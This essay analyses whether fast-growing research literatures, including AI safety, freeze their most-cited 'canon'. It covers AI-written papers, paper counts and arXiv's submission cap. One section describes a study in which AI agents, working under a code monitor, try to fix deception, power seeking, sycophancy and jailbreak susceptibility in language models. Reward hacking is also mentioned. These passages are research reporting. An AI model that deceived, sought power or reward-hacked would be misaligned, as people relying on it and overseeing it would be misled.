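The growth since 2024 is partly due to AI itself. arXiv says that AI tools speed up parts of research and also make it easy to produce papers of little value, and it now limits how many papers an author may submit each month. Gault quotes arXiv's complaints about thin papers, single studies split into several articles, and "dense, AI-written papers". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small proportion of authors for many of these papers.

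If nobody reads such papers, they do not compete with good ones for attention, but databases still count their references. Suppose people write 10,000 papers in a field and give 3% of their references to the canon. Software then writes another 10,000 papers with reference lists of the same length and gives 6% to the canon. The canon's citation share rises to 4.5%, although human authors cite as they did before. If the software cited more widely and gave the canon only 1%, the share would fall to 2%. In either case, citations would become a worse measure of what researchers read.

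*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) reports that natural scientists who used AI tools published more papers and received more citations than those who did not, but their research collectively covered a narrower range of topics. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the success, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first. The narrowing is easier to explain, because AI is most useful on topics with plenty of existing data, so scientists who want to use it have a reason to choose them.

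*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that once researchers began to write with language models, they posted more preprints and drew on a more varied set of earlier work. This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, since a scientist can cite obscure papers while working on the same topic as everyone else. The result is hopeful for the canon because, if language models help authors find papers they would otherwise have missed, citations could become less concentrated even as output grows.

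The effect of AI search tools on the canon will depend on how they rank papers. A tool that matches a question to the content of papers could help a new paper with no citations, whereas one that ranks by citation counts would favor the canon. Even a tool that ignored citations could create a new canon if millions of users asked similar questions and got the same few papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing has become a less reliable sign of good work. Readers may therefore rely more on the author's name, institution or citation count, which would strengthen the Matthew effect.

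### Turnover within one approach

Suppose that over five years new papers replaced all of the 50 most-cited papers in AI, and that every paper on both lists was about transformers. By Chu and Evans's measures this would be complete renewal, although in Kuhn's terms the field would be doing normal science very quickly. The turnover would not show whether a rival to the transformer could succeed.

Fast turnover of this kind should count as renewal of the canon and would show that new papers can still reach the top of a large field, contrary to the overload argument. It is not evidence that the field can change its approach, which is the kind of renewal Lu and colleagues worry about. They accept that agreement on one approach can be efficient, but argue that the next breakthrough will need ideas from outside it, and that a field may lose those ideas if everyone adopts the same approach. They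 also concede that nobody can yet tell which neglected ideas will matter.

Whether machine learning is an exception also depends on how large it was when its methods changed. The four AI sections of arXiv had about 3,000 papers in 2013, soon after AlexNet, and 37,626 in 2022. If the field consists of the people who read those papers, deep learning took over while the field was still small enough that Chu and Evans would expect new work to be able to enter the canon. The transformer arrived in 2017, when ICLR had about 490 submissions. The field has since grown much larger, and no rival design has displaced the transformer, as their theory predicts.

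By the broader OpenAlex count, the transformer looks like a real exception. AI made up 40% of computer science papers in 2017, so even if the field's total output that year was only average, it included about 80,000 AI papers. But many of these probably applied existing methods to practical problems and had little influence on which network design became standard.

The years since 2017 are also too few to show whether the field's size has slowed its progress. Neural networks took decades to displace their rivals when the field was far smaller, so nine years without a successor to the transformer could easily have happened in a field of any size.

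## Whether the AI safety literature faces the same problem

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Its literature includes technical posts on online forums as well as papers, and it has grown about as fast as AI research overall. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly its most-cited works change, so it is unknown whether its canon has ossified. But researchers have counted its papers and collected some data on citations and collaboration.

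### How many papers there are

The largest count of AI safety articles comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research through a large database of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or 7,500 a year on average, with yearly output growing by 312%. If output grew at a steady rate, it rose from about 3,300 articles in 2018 to 13,600 in 2023.

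ETO used a machine learning model to identify these articles and warns that some are false positives. Its definition of AI safety is also very broad. An earlier release, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, lists gender bias, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning among notable clusters of work. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, the Georgetown researchers chose not to limit the term to existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival). Some in the field criticize this wider use of "AI safety" and others welcome it.

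ETO's *AI safety* gives the latest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. It counts 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether. The previous release covered 2018 to 2023 and counted 45,000 articles, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the American count, but it fell by 12%. ETO probably changed its data or method between releases, so comparing them would give a misleading growth rate.

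Researchers who screen papers more strictly keep far fewer. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two citation databases in November 2023 for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then dropped papers for reasons such as having no clear safety motive or applying to a single narrow use, which left 383. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends this collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers, including preprints.

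*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) filtered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, first by keyword and then with a language model, to find those about AI safety or AI ethics. Of the papers kept, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, or roughly 500 a year.

| Count | What it covers | Papers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Very broad definition, applied by a model to a large database | about 45,000 | 2018–2023 |
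| Roytburg and Miller | Safety-only papers at 12 conferences | 2,874 | 2020–2025 |
| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | Peer-reviewed papers, plus preprints from selected laboratories and researchers | 1,780 | up to July 2025 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mostly peer-reviewed papers | 383 | up to November 2023 |

Reviews of a single topic cover even fewer papers. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) screened 172 papers and fully coded 85 of them.

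The field's workforce is also much smaller than one would expect from ETO's count. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. A commenter thought the analysis had missed dozens of organizations. But even 1,800 technical researchers, three times the estimate, would each have had to write seven or eight papers a year, without co-authors, to produce the 13,600 articles ETO counted. Most of those articles must come from people whose main job is something else.

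### What Chu and Evans's figures predict

In Chu and Evans's main comparison, the correlation between successive top-50 lists would be about 0.53 for a field with 13,600 papers a year and about 0.18 for a field with 500. So the forecast for AI safety depends heavily on which papers count as AI safety.

That comparison also mixes the effect of size with other differences between fields. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000:

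- On the pooled figures, the correlation rises by 0.245, from 0.25 to about 0.50.
- On the estimate that compares each subject only with itself, it rises by 0.091, to about 0.34.

At ETO's growth rate, tenfold growth takes about eight years. The regression's yearly trend adds another 0.05 over those years, which brings the second figure to 0.39. Size therefore contributes more than time does, whereas time contributes more in a field that doubles every ten to twelve years.

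Only the rise of 0.091 comes from the within-subject estimate. The starting value of 0.25 is fitted across all 241 subjects, so AI safety could start well above or below it. At the resulting value of 0.34, the ranking would still change a great deal from year to year.

A rise this small would also be hard to detect. With 50 papers, a rank correlation of about 0.3 has a standard error of roughly 0.14. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from one of 0.34 with reasonable confidence would take about 18 pairs of years at each size, even if the pairs were independent, but AI safety has had substantial output for only about a decade.

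It is also unclear which field's size matters. Safety researchers borrow methods from the rest of AI and have to follow at least some of that work. ETO's estimate that safety makes up about 2% of AI research implies about 375,000 AI articles a year. If overload depends on everything a researcher needs to follow, safety researchers already work in a very large field, even if their own specialty is small.

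### What the growth-rate explanation predicts

Houssard and colleagues attribute the problem to the growth rate, so by their explanation even a small field should have it if it grows fast enough. ETO's figures correspond to an α of about 0.28 in their model, which is twice the highest value in the 16 disciplines they studied but well within the range they simulated. In their simulations, the top 50 became more stable as the literature grew from 500 papers to 5,000, which is about the size of the narrower AI safety collections. If they are right, the AI safety canon should already be settling.

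Given the problems with their simulation, this forecast deserves little weight. Growth has also varied widely by country. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's count rose by 66% for articles with American authors, 365% for those with Chinese authors and 1,481% for those with Indian authors. These correspond to α values of about 0.10, 0.31 and 0.55. Researchers who mainly follow American work have therefore seen the literature grow no faster than some of the disciplines that Houssard and colleagues studied.

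Articles with Indian authors average 13 citations, compared with 48 for those with American authors. Part of the gap must come from age, since more of the Indian articles are recent. But even rarely cited papers cite others, so growth in their number could add citations to famous works without adding many papers that rival them.

### Evidence from citations and co-authorship

ETO's data allow a rough estimate of how concentrated citations are. ETO lists the most-cited 10% of articles from each year. Of the 11,829 articles with American authors, 1,643 are in this group. They average 235 citations each, or about 387,000 of the roughly 569,000 citations to all American articles. So 14% of the articles received 68% of the citations. For Chinese articles, the figures are 14% and 65%.

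Citations to AI safety articles are distributed very unequally, but so are citations in most fields, and the totals include citations from outside AI safety. The totals also don't show whether the same articles are the most cited every year.

Citations are also unequal in a much smaller field close to AI safety. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI and found that most attracted few citations while a handful attracted very many. A literature that small can hardly have overloaded its readers by itself, so the same inequality in AI safety would not be evidence of overload.

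In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an early map of the field, Kirchner and colleagues studied AI alignment, which they define as research to ensure that AI benefits humans. They found that the field was growing fast and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. Their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, reports that output per researcher was very uneven and that six people had each published more than 60 articles. The data predate ChatGPT, and such uneven output doesn't mean that the old papers of these prolific researchers remain the most cited.

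Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, which they consider a more direct sign of engagement than citations. They found that 83% of links joined people within the same community, either safety or ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile.

But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, that figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people in the network having very many collaborators, and little of it from the divide between safety and ethics.

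In their data, just 1,233 of the 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety had more than one paper, so the field is evidently open to people who have not published in it before. An open field might renew its canon more easily, since outsiders in the life sciences brought in different literature after a leading scientist died. But someone writing a single safety paper may cite only the best-known works.

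### Founding texts and shared training

AI safety has a few texts that nearly everyone in the field knows. Roytburg and Miller trace the field's origins to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that very capable AI could threaten humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, then turned such concerns into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its performance is scored.

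In Newman's first-mover model, early papers like these have a citation advantage. If the literature has grown at ETO's rate throughout, less than a tenth of the papers published by the end of 2025 had appeared by the end of 2016. Among the network-theory papers that Newman studied, a paper a tenth of the way through in order of publication could be expected to receive about seven times as many citations as one in the middle.

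The model may not apply, though, because AI safety has no clear beginning. Machine learning researchers worked on robustness and interpretability before many people grouped these topics under AI safety.

Shared training could have a similar effect. Newcomers often enter AI safety through short courses and fellowships, where many read the same introductory texts. Chu and Evans think university reading lists pass on a field's canon, and a few popular programs might do so more uniformly than hundreds of departments. Nobody seems to have checked whether people who took these courses cite the founding texts more often than other authors do.

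### Automated researchers

Automation could increase the number of safety papers much faster than hiring can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that try to correct faults in smaller language models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The ten faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

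For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results.
2. Propose a training method and write a short paper about it, with at least five references.
3. Train the model for about 30 minutes, once a monitoring program has approved the code.
4. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, then post the result for the other agents.

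The agents produced 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper. That is more than half the number of safety papers that Roytburg and Miller found at 12 conferences over six years. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, excluding training hardware. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

Most of the agents settled on whatever approach dominated the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The variety of methods declined only slightly during the runs, while scores kept improving.

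If such papers entered the literature, they could concentrate citations considerably. If each had exactly five references and 98% of the papers cited the same earlier work, that work would receive almost 20% of their citations. That is more than three times the combined share of the most-cited 0.1% of papers in Chu and Evans's largest field. The real effect would be smaller, because published papers usually have far more than five references.

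The agents all ran on the same model and shared a survey and a leaderboard, which is probably enough to explain why they converged. Limited reading time is an unlikely cause. The usual approach may also have been a good one. In a single test on sycophancy, agents with the literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20.7% for agents without it.

The agents also switched to preference optimization for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) once it scored higher than the method they had started with. With a scoreboard, a new method can gain prominence immediately, without first building up citations.

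A language model rated the human researchers' ideas about as novel as the agents' winning methods. The human ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' methods. When Chen and colleagues made two agents discard ideas that were not novel enough, the agents' ratings rose to 64 and 66. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

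A greater danger may be that automation multiplies only certain kinds of work. These agents need a benchmark to improve against, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures often lack one. Papers on easily measured faults could then crowd out the rest, even if the methods in those papers changed every year.

### Reasons to expect turnover

AI developers replace their models often, so safety results can go out of date quickly. A study of a flaw in a 2022 model may be of little use to someone working on a 2026 model, whereas Bradford's protein test has lasted partly because proteins have stayed the same. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need adjusting as models become more capable.

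The works that the automated researchers relied on are some evidence of turnover. The main ones that Chen and colleagues name for sycophancy, power seeking and jailbreaks date from 2023 and 2024, so the dominant literature in 2026 was two or three years old, too recent to be part of the field's early canon. However, reward hacking was one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda and is one of the ten faults in the 2026 study. The field may be replacing its methods quickly while keeping many of its original problems.

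Sparse autoencoders may be a method that gained and then lost favor. Researchers use them to break down a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* cites a 2023 paper for the technique and lists it among the methods found only in safety research. Some researchers have since lost enthusiasm for it. But citations may not reflect a method's loss of favor, because papers that criticize or replace the method also cite it.

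Much of the field's discussion also takes place outside citation databases. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) reports that arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts, held a large portion of published alignment research. In a 2022 survey described in *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half the respondents called the forum their main platform for sharing research. A post can change what people work on without receiving an indexed citation, so the ideas discussed on the forum could change while the list of most-cited papers stayed the same.

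The forum could also have a fixed canon. Readers can see how many votes a post has, and the music-market experiments suggest that visible popularity makes things more popular. Citation data wouldn't show this either.

By the narrower counts, the field is still small enough to follow. Five hundred conference papers a year is about ten a week, few enough for a diligent researcher to skim all the abstracts. Someone trying to follow the 13,600 articles in ETO's count could more plausibly be overloaded, but few people are likely to need all of them.

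### What researchers say about neglected ideas

Some researchers argue that AI safety overlooks useful work, but they blame how the field is defined more than how many papers it produces. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that treating AI safety as a matter of existential risk excludes people who approach it differently. They want the field to draw more on older safety engineering, such as the methods that make aircraft reliable.

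*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* warns that separate communities can rediscover each other's concepts without citing or learning from each other. Only 163 of the 3,555 safety and ethics papers it covers discussed the other field in any depth or clearly connected the two fields' concerns. A language model made the initial ratings, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The low number is good evidence of separation, but it doesn't show that the other papers were missing anything necessary.

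*Unintentional AI safety research* proposes searching ordinary AI papers for results that are useful for safety, whether or not their authors intended them to be. In 2019, 15,920 authors submitted work to the NeurIPS conference alone. If useful results are scattered among such papers, safety researchers could miss them by not looking there.

These problems could arise in a field of any size. Publishing fewer safety papers would not help a researcher find an idea in aviation engineering or AI ethics. Growth might still make them worse if researchers respond to a larger literature by reading only work in their own specialty.

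### A test of turnover

Researchers could measure turnover mostly with existing data. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* comes with a public collection of papers and code, to which they could add forum posts and the references in each paper and post. They should repeat the test with a broader collection, since the result may depend on what counts as AI safety. They should also label papers written mainly by AI and run the test with and without them.

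How researchers choose the papers could easily bias the result. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) started from 576 papers that cited four earlier works. Those four would probably head the most-cited list every year because the papers were chosen for citing them, though this is a sensible way to find papers on value alignment. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* used groups of papers linked by citations to find work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Such groups could serve as subtopics, but they have a milder form of the same bias. Selecting papers by their text would avoid it.

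The test also needs a null model for noise, to estimate how much the list would change if only chance were at work:

1. Split one year's papers at random into two halves, and list the 50 works that each half cites most, whatever their age.
2. Draw papers from the following year until they contain as many references as one half, and list their 50 most-cited works.
3. Count how many works on the first half's list are missing from the second half's list, and how many are missing from the following year's list.
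4. Repeat the random draws 1,000 times and average the counts.

The two halves come from the same year, so chance alone explains the differences between them. If their lists differ by 18 works and lists from successive years differ by 30, then roughly 12 of the 50 places changed for reasons other than chance. If successive years differed by only 19, the canon would hardly be changing, even though comparing the yearly lists alone would suggest that more than a third of it changed every year. Using the same number of references in every year would also stop later lists from looking more stable just because the field had grown.

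The years 2016 to 2025 give only nine pairs of successive years, too few to detect the small change that Chu and Evans's regression predicts. Splitting the literature into twenty subtopics would give up to 180 pairs, although they would not be fully independent. Subtopics also differ in size and growth rate within the same year, so they could help separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
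|---|---|
| Field size | Turnover beyond chance is lowest in the largest subtopics, even among those growing at the same rate |
| Growth rate | It is lowest in the fastest-growing subtopics, even among those of the same size |
| First movers | The works that stay on the list date mostly from a subtopic's first years, whatever its size or growth rate |
| No ossification | Turnover beyond chance stays steady as output multiplies |

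If the lists turned out to be stable, someone would have to read the works on them to judge whether that was worrying. A list mostly of benchmarks, datasets and standard training methods would be no more worrying than Bradford's long run at the top of molecular biology. It would be more worrying if the list consisted of research agendas from around 2016 and newer agendas almost never joined them.

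## Submission limits and other remedies

Chu and Evans doubt that anyone could get researchers to publish fewer papers, which is the obvious remedy if publishing too many causes a canon to ossify. Few people would accept closing journals and research institutions or cutting the number of scientists. Even a researcher who fully agreed with Chu and Evans could not write less without harming their own career and those of their students and colleagues.

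They also warn that a limit on papers, without other changes in incentives, could favor safe work. Suppose a researcher has three ideas but may submit only two papers. Two of the ideas are safe, each with a 60% chance of acceptance, and the third is bold, with a 20% chance. If the university counts accepted papers, the researcher will drop the bold idea. The researcher has reason to drop a safe one instead only if the university values a successful bold paper more than three times as highly as a safe one.

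### Chu and Evans's proposals

Chu and Evans suggest four other changes:

1. A clearer hierarchy of journals, in which the most prestigious give space to work less rooted in the canon.
2. Hiring and promotion that reward fewer, deeper and more novel papers.
3. A widely used measure of how novel a paper is relative to the canon.
4. Graduate training that teaches students to appreciate unfamiliar ideas.

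They did not test any of these, and they admit that none would be easy to introduce in a large field.

The first proposal addresses interference between new ideas, because a leading journal can show an idea to a whole field at once. The experiments on list order suggest that prominence brings citations, though only a few per paper. But prestigious journals already exist, and Park and colleagues found that average disruption scores fell in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* too. Any benefit would have to come from choosing different papers, and such choices depend heavily on luck, as the two NeurIPS committees showed when they disagreed about which papers to highlight.

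Curated review, in which experts publicly recommend papers that are already online, could reduce the role of luck by using many panels. If each of ten panels independently had a 10% chance of picking a given good paper, the paper would have a 65% chance of at least one recommendation. But ten lists would divide readers' attention, and a paper enters the canon only if much of the field notices it.

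The second proposal would remove a reason to write so many papers. Whether it would produce better ones depends on how much extra time improves a paper. Suppose every paper has a 10% chance of becoming important. A researcher who writes 20 papers has an 88% chance of writing at least one important paper, while a researcher who writes five has a 41% chance. For five papers to match 20, each would need a 34% chance, so the extra time would have to more than triple a paper's chance of becoming important. A promotion committee that reads only a candidate's five best papers would still reward writing more, because someone who has written 20 can choose the best five.

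A measure of novelty would be easy to manipulate. Lin, Evans and Wu's test depends on the median pair of journals in a reference list. Ten references to ten journals in one specialty make 45 ordinary pairs. Adding four references to journals in unrelated fields creates 46 more pairs. If all of these are unusual, the median pair is unusual too, and the paper becomes "highly atypical" although its argument is the same. A measure that penalized citations to the canon would be even easier to satisfy, since authors could leave famous papers out. The canon's citation share would then fall without any new idea gaining attention.

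Chu and Evans's own results give little support to the fourth proposal. Their regressions suggest that a field's current size affects citations far more than its size when authors entered it, so students who learn to value obscure work may still cite the canon once they work in a crowded field. But field size at entry is only a rough stand-in for training, so the regressions don't rule out a benefit from teaching students differently.

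| Proposal | What would show success | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Journal space for unusual work | Papers that editors narrowly accept for this space enter the top 50 more often than papers they narrowly reject | Authors of good conventional papers |
| Rewards for fewer, deeper papers | Researchers at universities that adopt the policy publish less but have at least as many papers in the top 1% ten years later | Prolific authors of good work, and newcomers whose few papers are unlucky |
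| A measure of novelty | High-scoring papers are still more likely to enter the canon after the score begins to affect careers | Authors who honestly cite standard methods |
| Changed graduate training | Graduates cite more little-known papers that later become canonical than earlier graduates of the same programs did | Students, who have less time for work that employers expect them to know |

### arXiv's cap

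Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month, in any subject. Since 2024, nobody may have more than three papers awaiting a decision at once. The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, since moderators spend time on them too, but papers withdrawn before publication do not. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

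According to Boboris, there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could produce papers, and moderators dealt with the few submitters who far exceeded it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain. September's record number of submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers. In *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, Cutts (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at about 300, which works out to 135 papers each that month. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich says the resulting delays for people who submit good papers can last days or weeks.

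Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. Its stated purpose is to divide moderators' time fairly, not to help new ideas compete with famous ones.

arXiv had already tried narrower restrictions. In late 2025 it began to require peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science. The Decoder notes that arXiv had never officially accepted these types of paper, although moderators could let them in. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI-generated text. Research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

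The endorsement rule that arXiv introduced in January 2026 probably matters more to newcomers than the cap. First-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to GeekWeek's *Coraz więcej artykułów naukowych to dzieło AI. Wydawcy wprowadzili nowe reguły*. This could keep out some of the people who renew a field, such as the outsiders who entered life-science fields after eminent scientists there died. But an author needs only one endorser, so a single leading scientist can't block a challenger.

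The cap itself barely affects a newcomer with one paper, who would benefit from a shorter queue. It mainly hurts people who work quickly and alone. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. A ten-person laboratory could upload 20 papers a month this way, compared with two for a lone researcher. One mistaken rejection would also use up half of the lone researcher's monthly allowance.

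Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap limits the scientific record to what volunteer moderators have time for, rather than letting it reflect how much science people are doing. With AI tools and automated laboratories, researchers can now get from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions. The complaint is reasonable for researchers who are both fast and careful, but moderators' time already limited what arXiv could post before the cap, and the resulting delays also affected people who submitted one paper a year. An author who exceeds the cap can wait until the next month or publish elsewhere.

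Cutts is more sympathetic to the cap, arguing that publication is not the same as scientific progress and that slowing down might help. Cutts draws an analogy with a pen-pal app, where delaying every message led to fewer and more thoughtful letters. The analogy leaves out the career incentive to publish many papers, which pen pals don't have when they write letters.

### Limits at journals and other servers

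Cutts writes that several journals and conferences have adopted similar policies. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) began a one-year trial of a submission cap on July 1, 2026, according to PMRA's *JPART Submission Cap Pilot* (2026). JPART (2026) says the cap is meant to protect its reviewers and the quality of its editorial process, and largely blames generative AI for the rise in submissions.

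A limit at one journal does little to reduce the size of a field, because authors can send their other papers to its competitors. At a leading journal, a limit may also encourage authors to use their few submissions on the papers most likely to be accepted, as Chu and Evans feared.

A submission cap affects different people depending on whom it counts. Large groups can avoid a cap that counts only the person who submits, as arXiv's does. A cap that counts every author is harder to avoid, but a supervisor who has reached the limit must either leave their name off a student's paper or ask the student to wait. The student may lose a well-known co-author or several months.

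SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, restricted a topic instead. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that for about three months from November 2025 it turned away most papers about AI, with exceptions for some empirical research on AI in society. The aim was to relieve moderators, encourage AI-oriented authors to go elsewhere and gain time to write a policy. Such a pause can reduce the workload quickly, but it also turns away good papers, which is a particular problem when the topic is new.

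The Center for Open Science went further and closed its general preprint server to new submissions on August 25, 2025. Existing papers stayed online, and 14 servers run by particular research communities were unaffected (Center for Open Science, *Suspension of Submissions to Generalist Preprint Server for Review and Next Steps*, 2025). The center gave a broader reason than protecting moderators. It said it wanted to review how people used the server, how moderation worked, and whether the server was advancing open scholarship (OSF Preprints, 2025).

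The general server took most kinds of work that had no server of its own. Closing it may therefore have been hardest on authors whose work fits no established category, including some who do the unusual work that Chu and Evans want to encourage. Researchers could test this by checking whether the kinds of papers it used to host appeared elsewhere, and whether they took longer to get their first citations.

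### Whether a cap could renew the canon

arXiv's cap may not reduce the number of papers much. Just 20,182 people submitting two papers each could match September's record. For an invented example, suppose 30,000 people upload 40,000 papers in a month. Of these people, 26,000 upload one paper, 3,000 upload two and 1,000 upload eight. The cap blocks six papers from each of the last group, or 6,000 in all, a cut of 15%. If those people find co-authors to upload the extra papers, the cut is zero.

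The table uses two of Chu and Evans's estimates to project how such a cut might change the correlation between successive top-50 lists. One comes from the comparison within subjects (0.091 per tenfold change in size) and the other from the main comparison across all subjects and years (0.245).

| Cut in a field's yearly papers | Fall in correlation, within subjects | Fall in correlation, main comparison |
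|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| 50% | 0.027 | 0.074 |
| 90% | 0.091 | 0.245 |

By the better-supported estimate, cutting a field's output by 15% would offset about one year of the regression's upward trend, and halving it would offset less than five years. This assumes that shrinking a field reverses the effect of growth, which may not be true, because readers who have come to rely on famous papers might keep citing them.

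The cut might not last either. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that arXiv's submissions from January to September 2026 were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025. At that rate, growth would cancel out a 15% cut in about seven months. The cap would do little if the growth comes from new authors, but more if it comes mainly from people submitting more papers each. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author.

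A cap on preprints also may not reduce the number of published papers, which is what Chu and Evans counted. Someone who writes four papers in October and none in November can post two in each month. If few people read the papers the cap blocks, blocking them would save moderators time but would not bring new ideas many more readers.

Submission totals will give the first evidence of the cap's effect, but they will be easy to misread. September's total was 40% above the average for the previous eight months, so October's might fall even without the cap. Comparing October 2026 with October 2025 would avoid seasonal differences but would not account for the underlying growth in submissions.

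Evidence about the canon will take years, and two side effects could make the cap look more successful than it is. With fewer papers to rank, the top 0.1% contains fewer papers and so has a smaller share of citations, even if the remaining authors cite as before. Fewer papers also make fewer citations, which by itself makes the top-50 list look less stable. Researchers should therefore measure the citation share of a fixed number of top papers, and randomly discard citations from before the cap until the totals match.

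They could then compare arXiv sections where many people used to submit more than two papers a month with sections where few did. If the cap helps new ideas, more new papers should enter the top 50 in the first group after October 2026, with no similar rise in the second.

### Funding for unusual work

Other remedies are meant to change which work gets done. In a funding lottery, reviewers remove proposals that fall below a basic standard, and the funder picks the winners at random from the rest. Reviewers in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues gave low scores to highly novel proposals. A lottery limits the effect of such scores, but only for proposals that meet the basic standard.

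If 100 researchers apply for ten grants and 50 proposals pass the first cut, eight of them novel, the lottery will give the novel proposals 1.6 grants on average. Ranking by score would fund more novel proposals than that only if at least two of the eight scored in the top ten. Newcomers would probably benefit from the lottery, because reputation doesn't affect the draw. Applicants whose proposals would have won on their scores, including established researchers with good conventional projects, would be less likely to get grants.

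A lottery's results are also easier to judge, because only chance separates the winners from the losers in the draw. But papers enter the canon so rarely that a small lottery would provide little evidence. Suppose 1% of the losers' papers reach the top 1% of their field and winning a grant doubles that rate. A funder would need about 2,300 papers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if papers by the same researcher tend to succeed or fail together.

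The case for funding small teams rests mostly on Wu and colleagues' finding that small teams disrupt existing ideas while large ones develop them. Huang and Xie dispute this finding. Even if it is correct, small teams may choose different problems, in which case splitting up a large team would not make its work more original.

Splitting up teams could also increase the number of papers. If 100 researchers work in 20 teams of five and each team writes two papers a year, they produce 40 papers. In 50 teams of two, at the same rate per team, they would produce 100. If Chu and Evans are right about field size, the additional papers would work against the originality the funder wanted from smaller teams.

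A funder could test a policy of favoring small teams by randomly giving similar projects either one large grant or several small ones of the same total value. The policy would succeed if the small teams produced more papers per dollar that entered the canon, a measure that does not rely on the disruption index. Researchers whose work needs large groups, such as those who build particle detectors, would lose most if funders adopted the policy everywhere.
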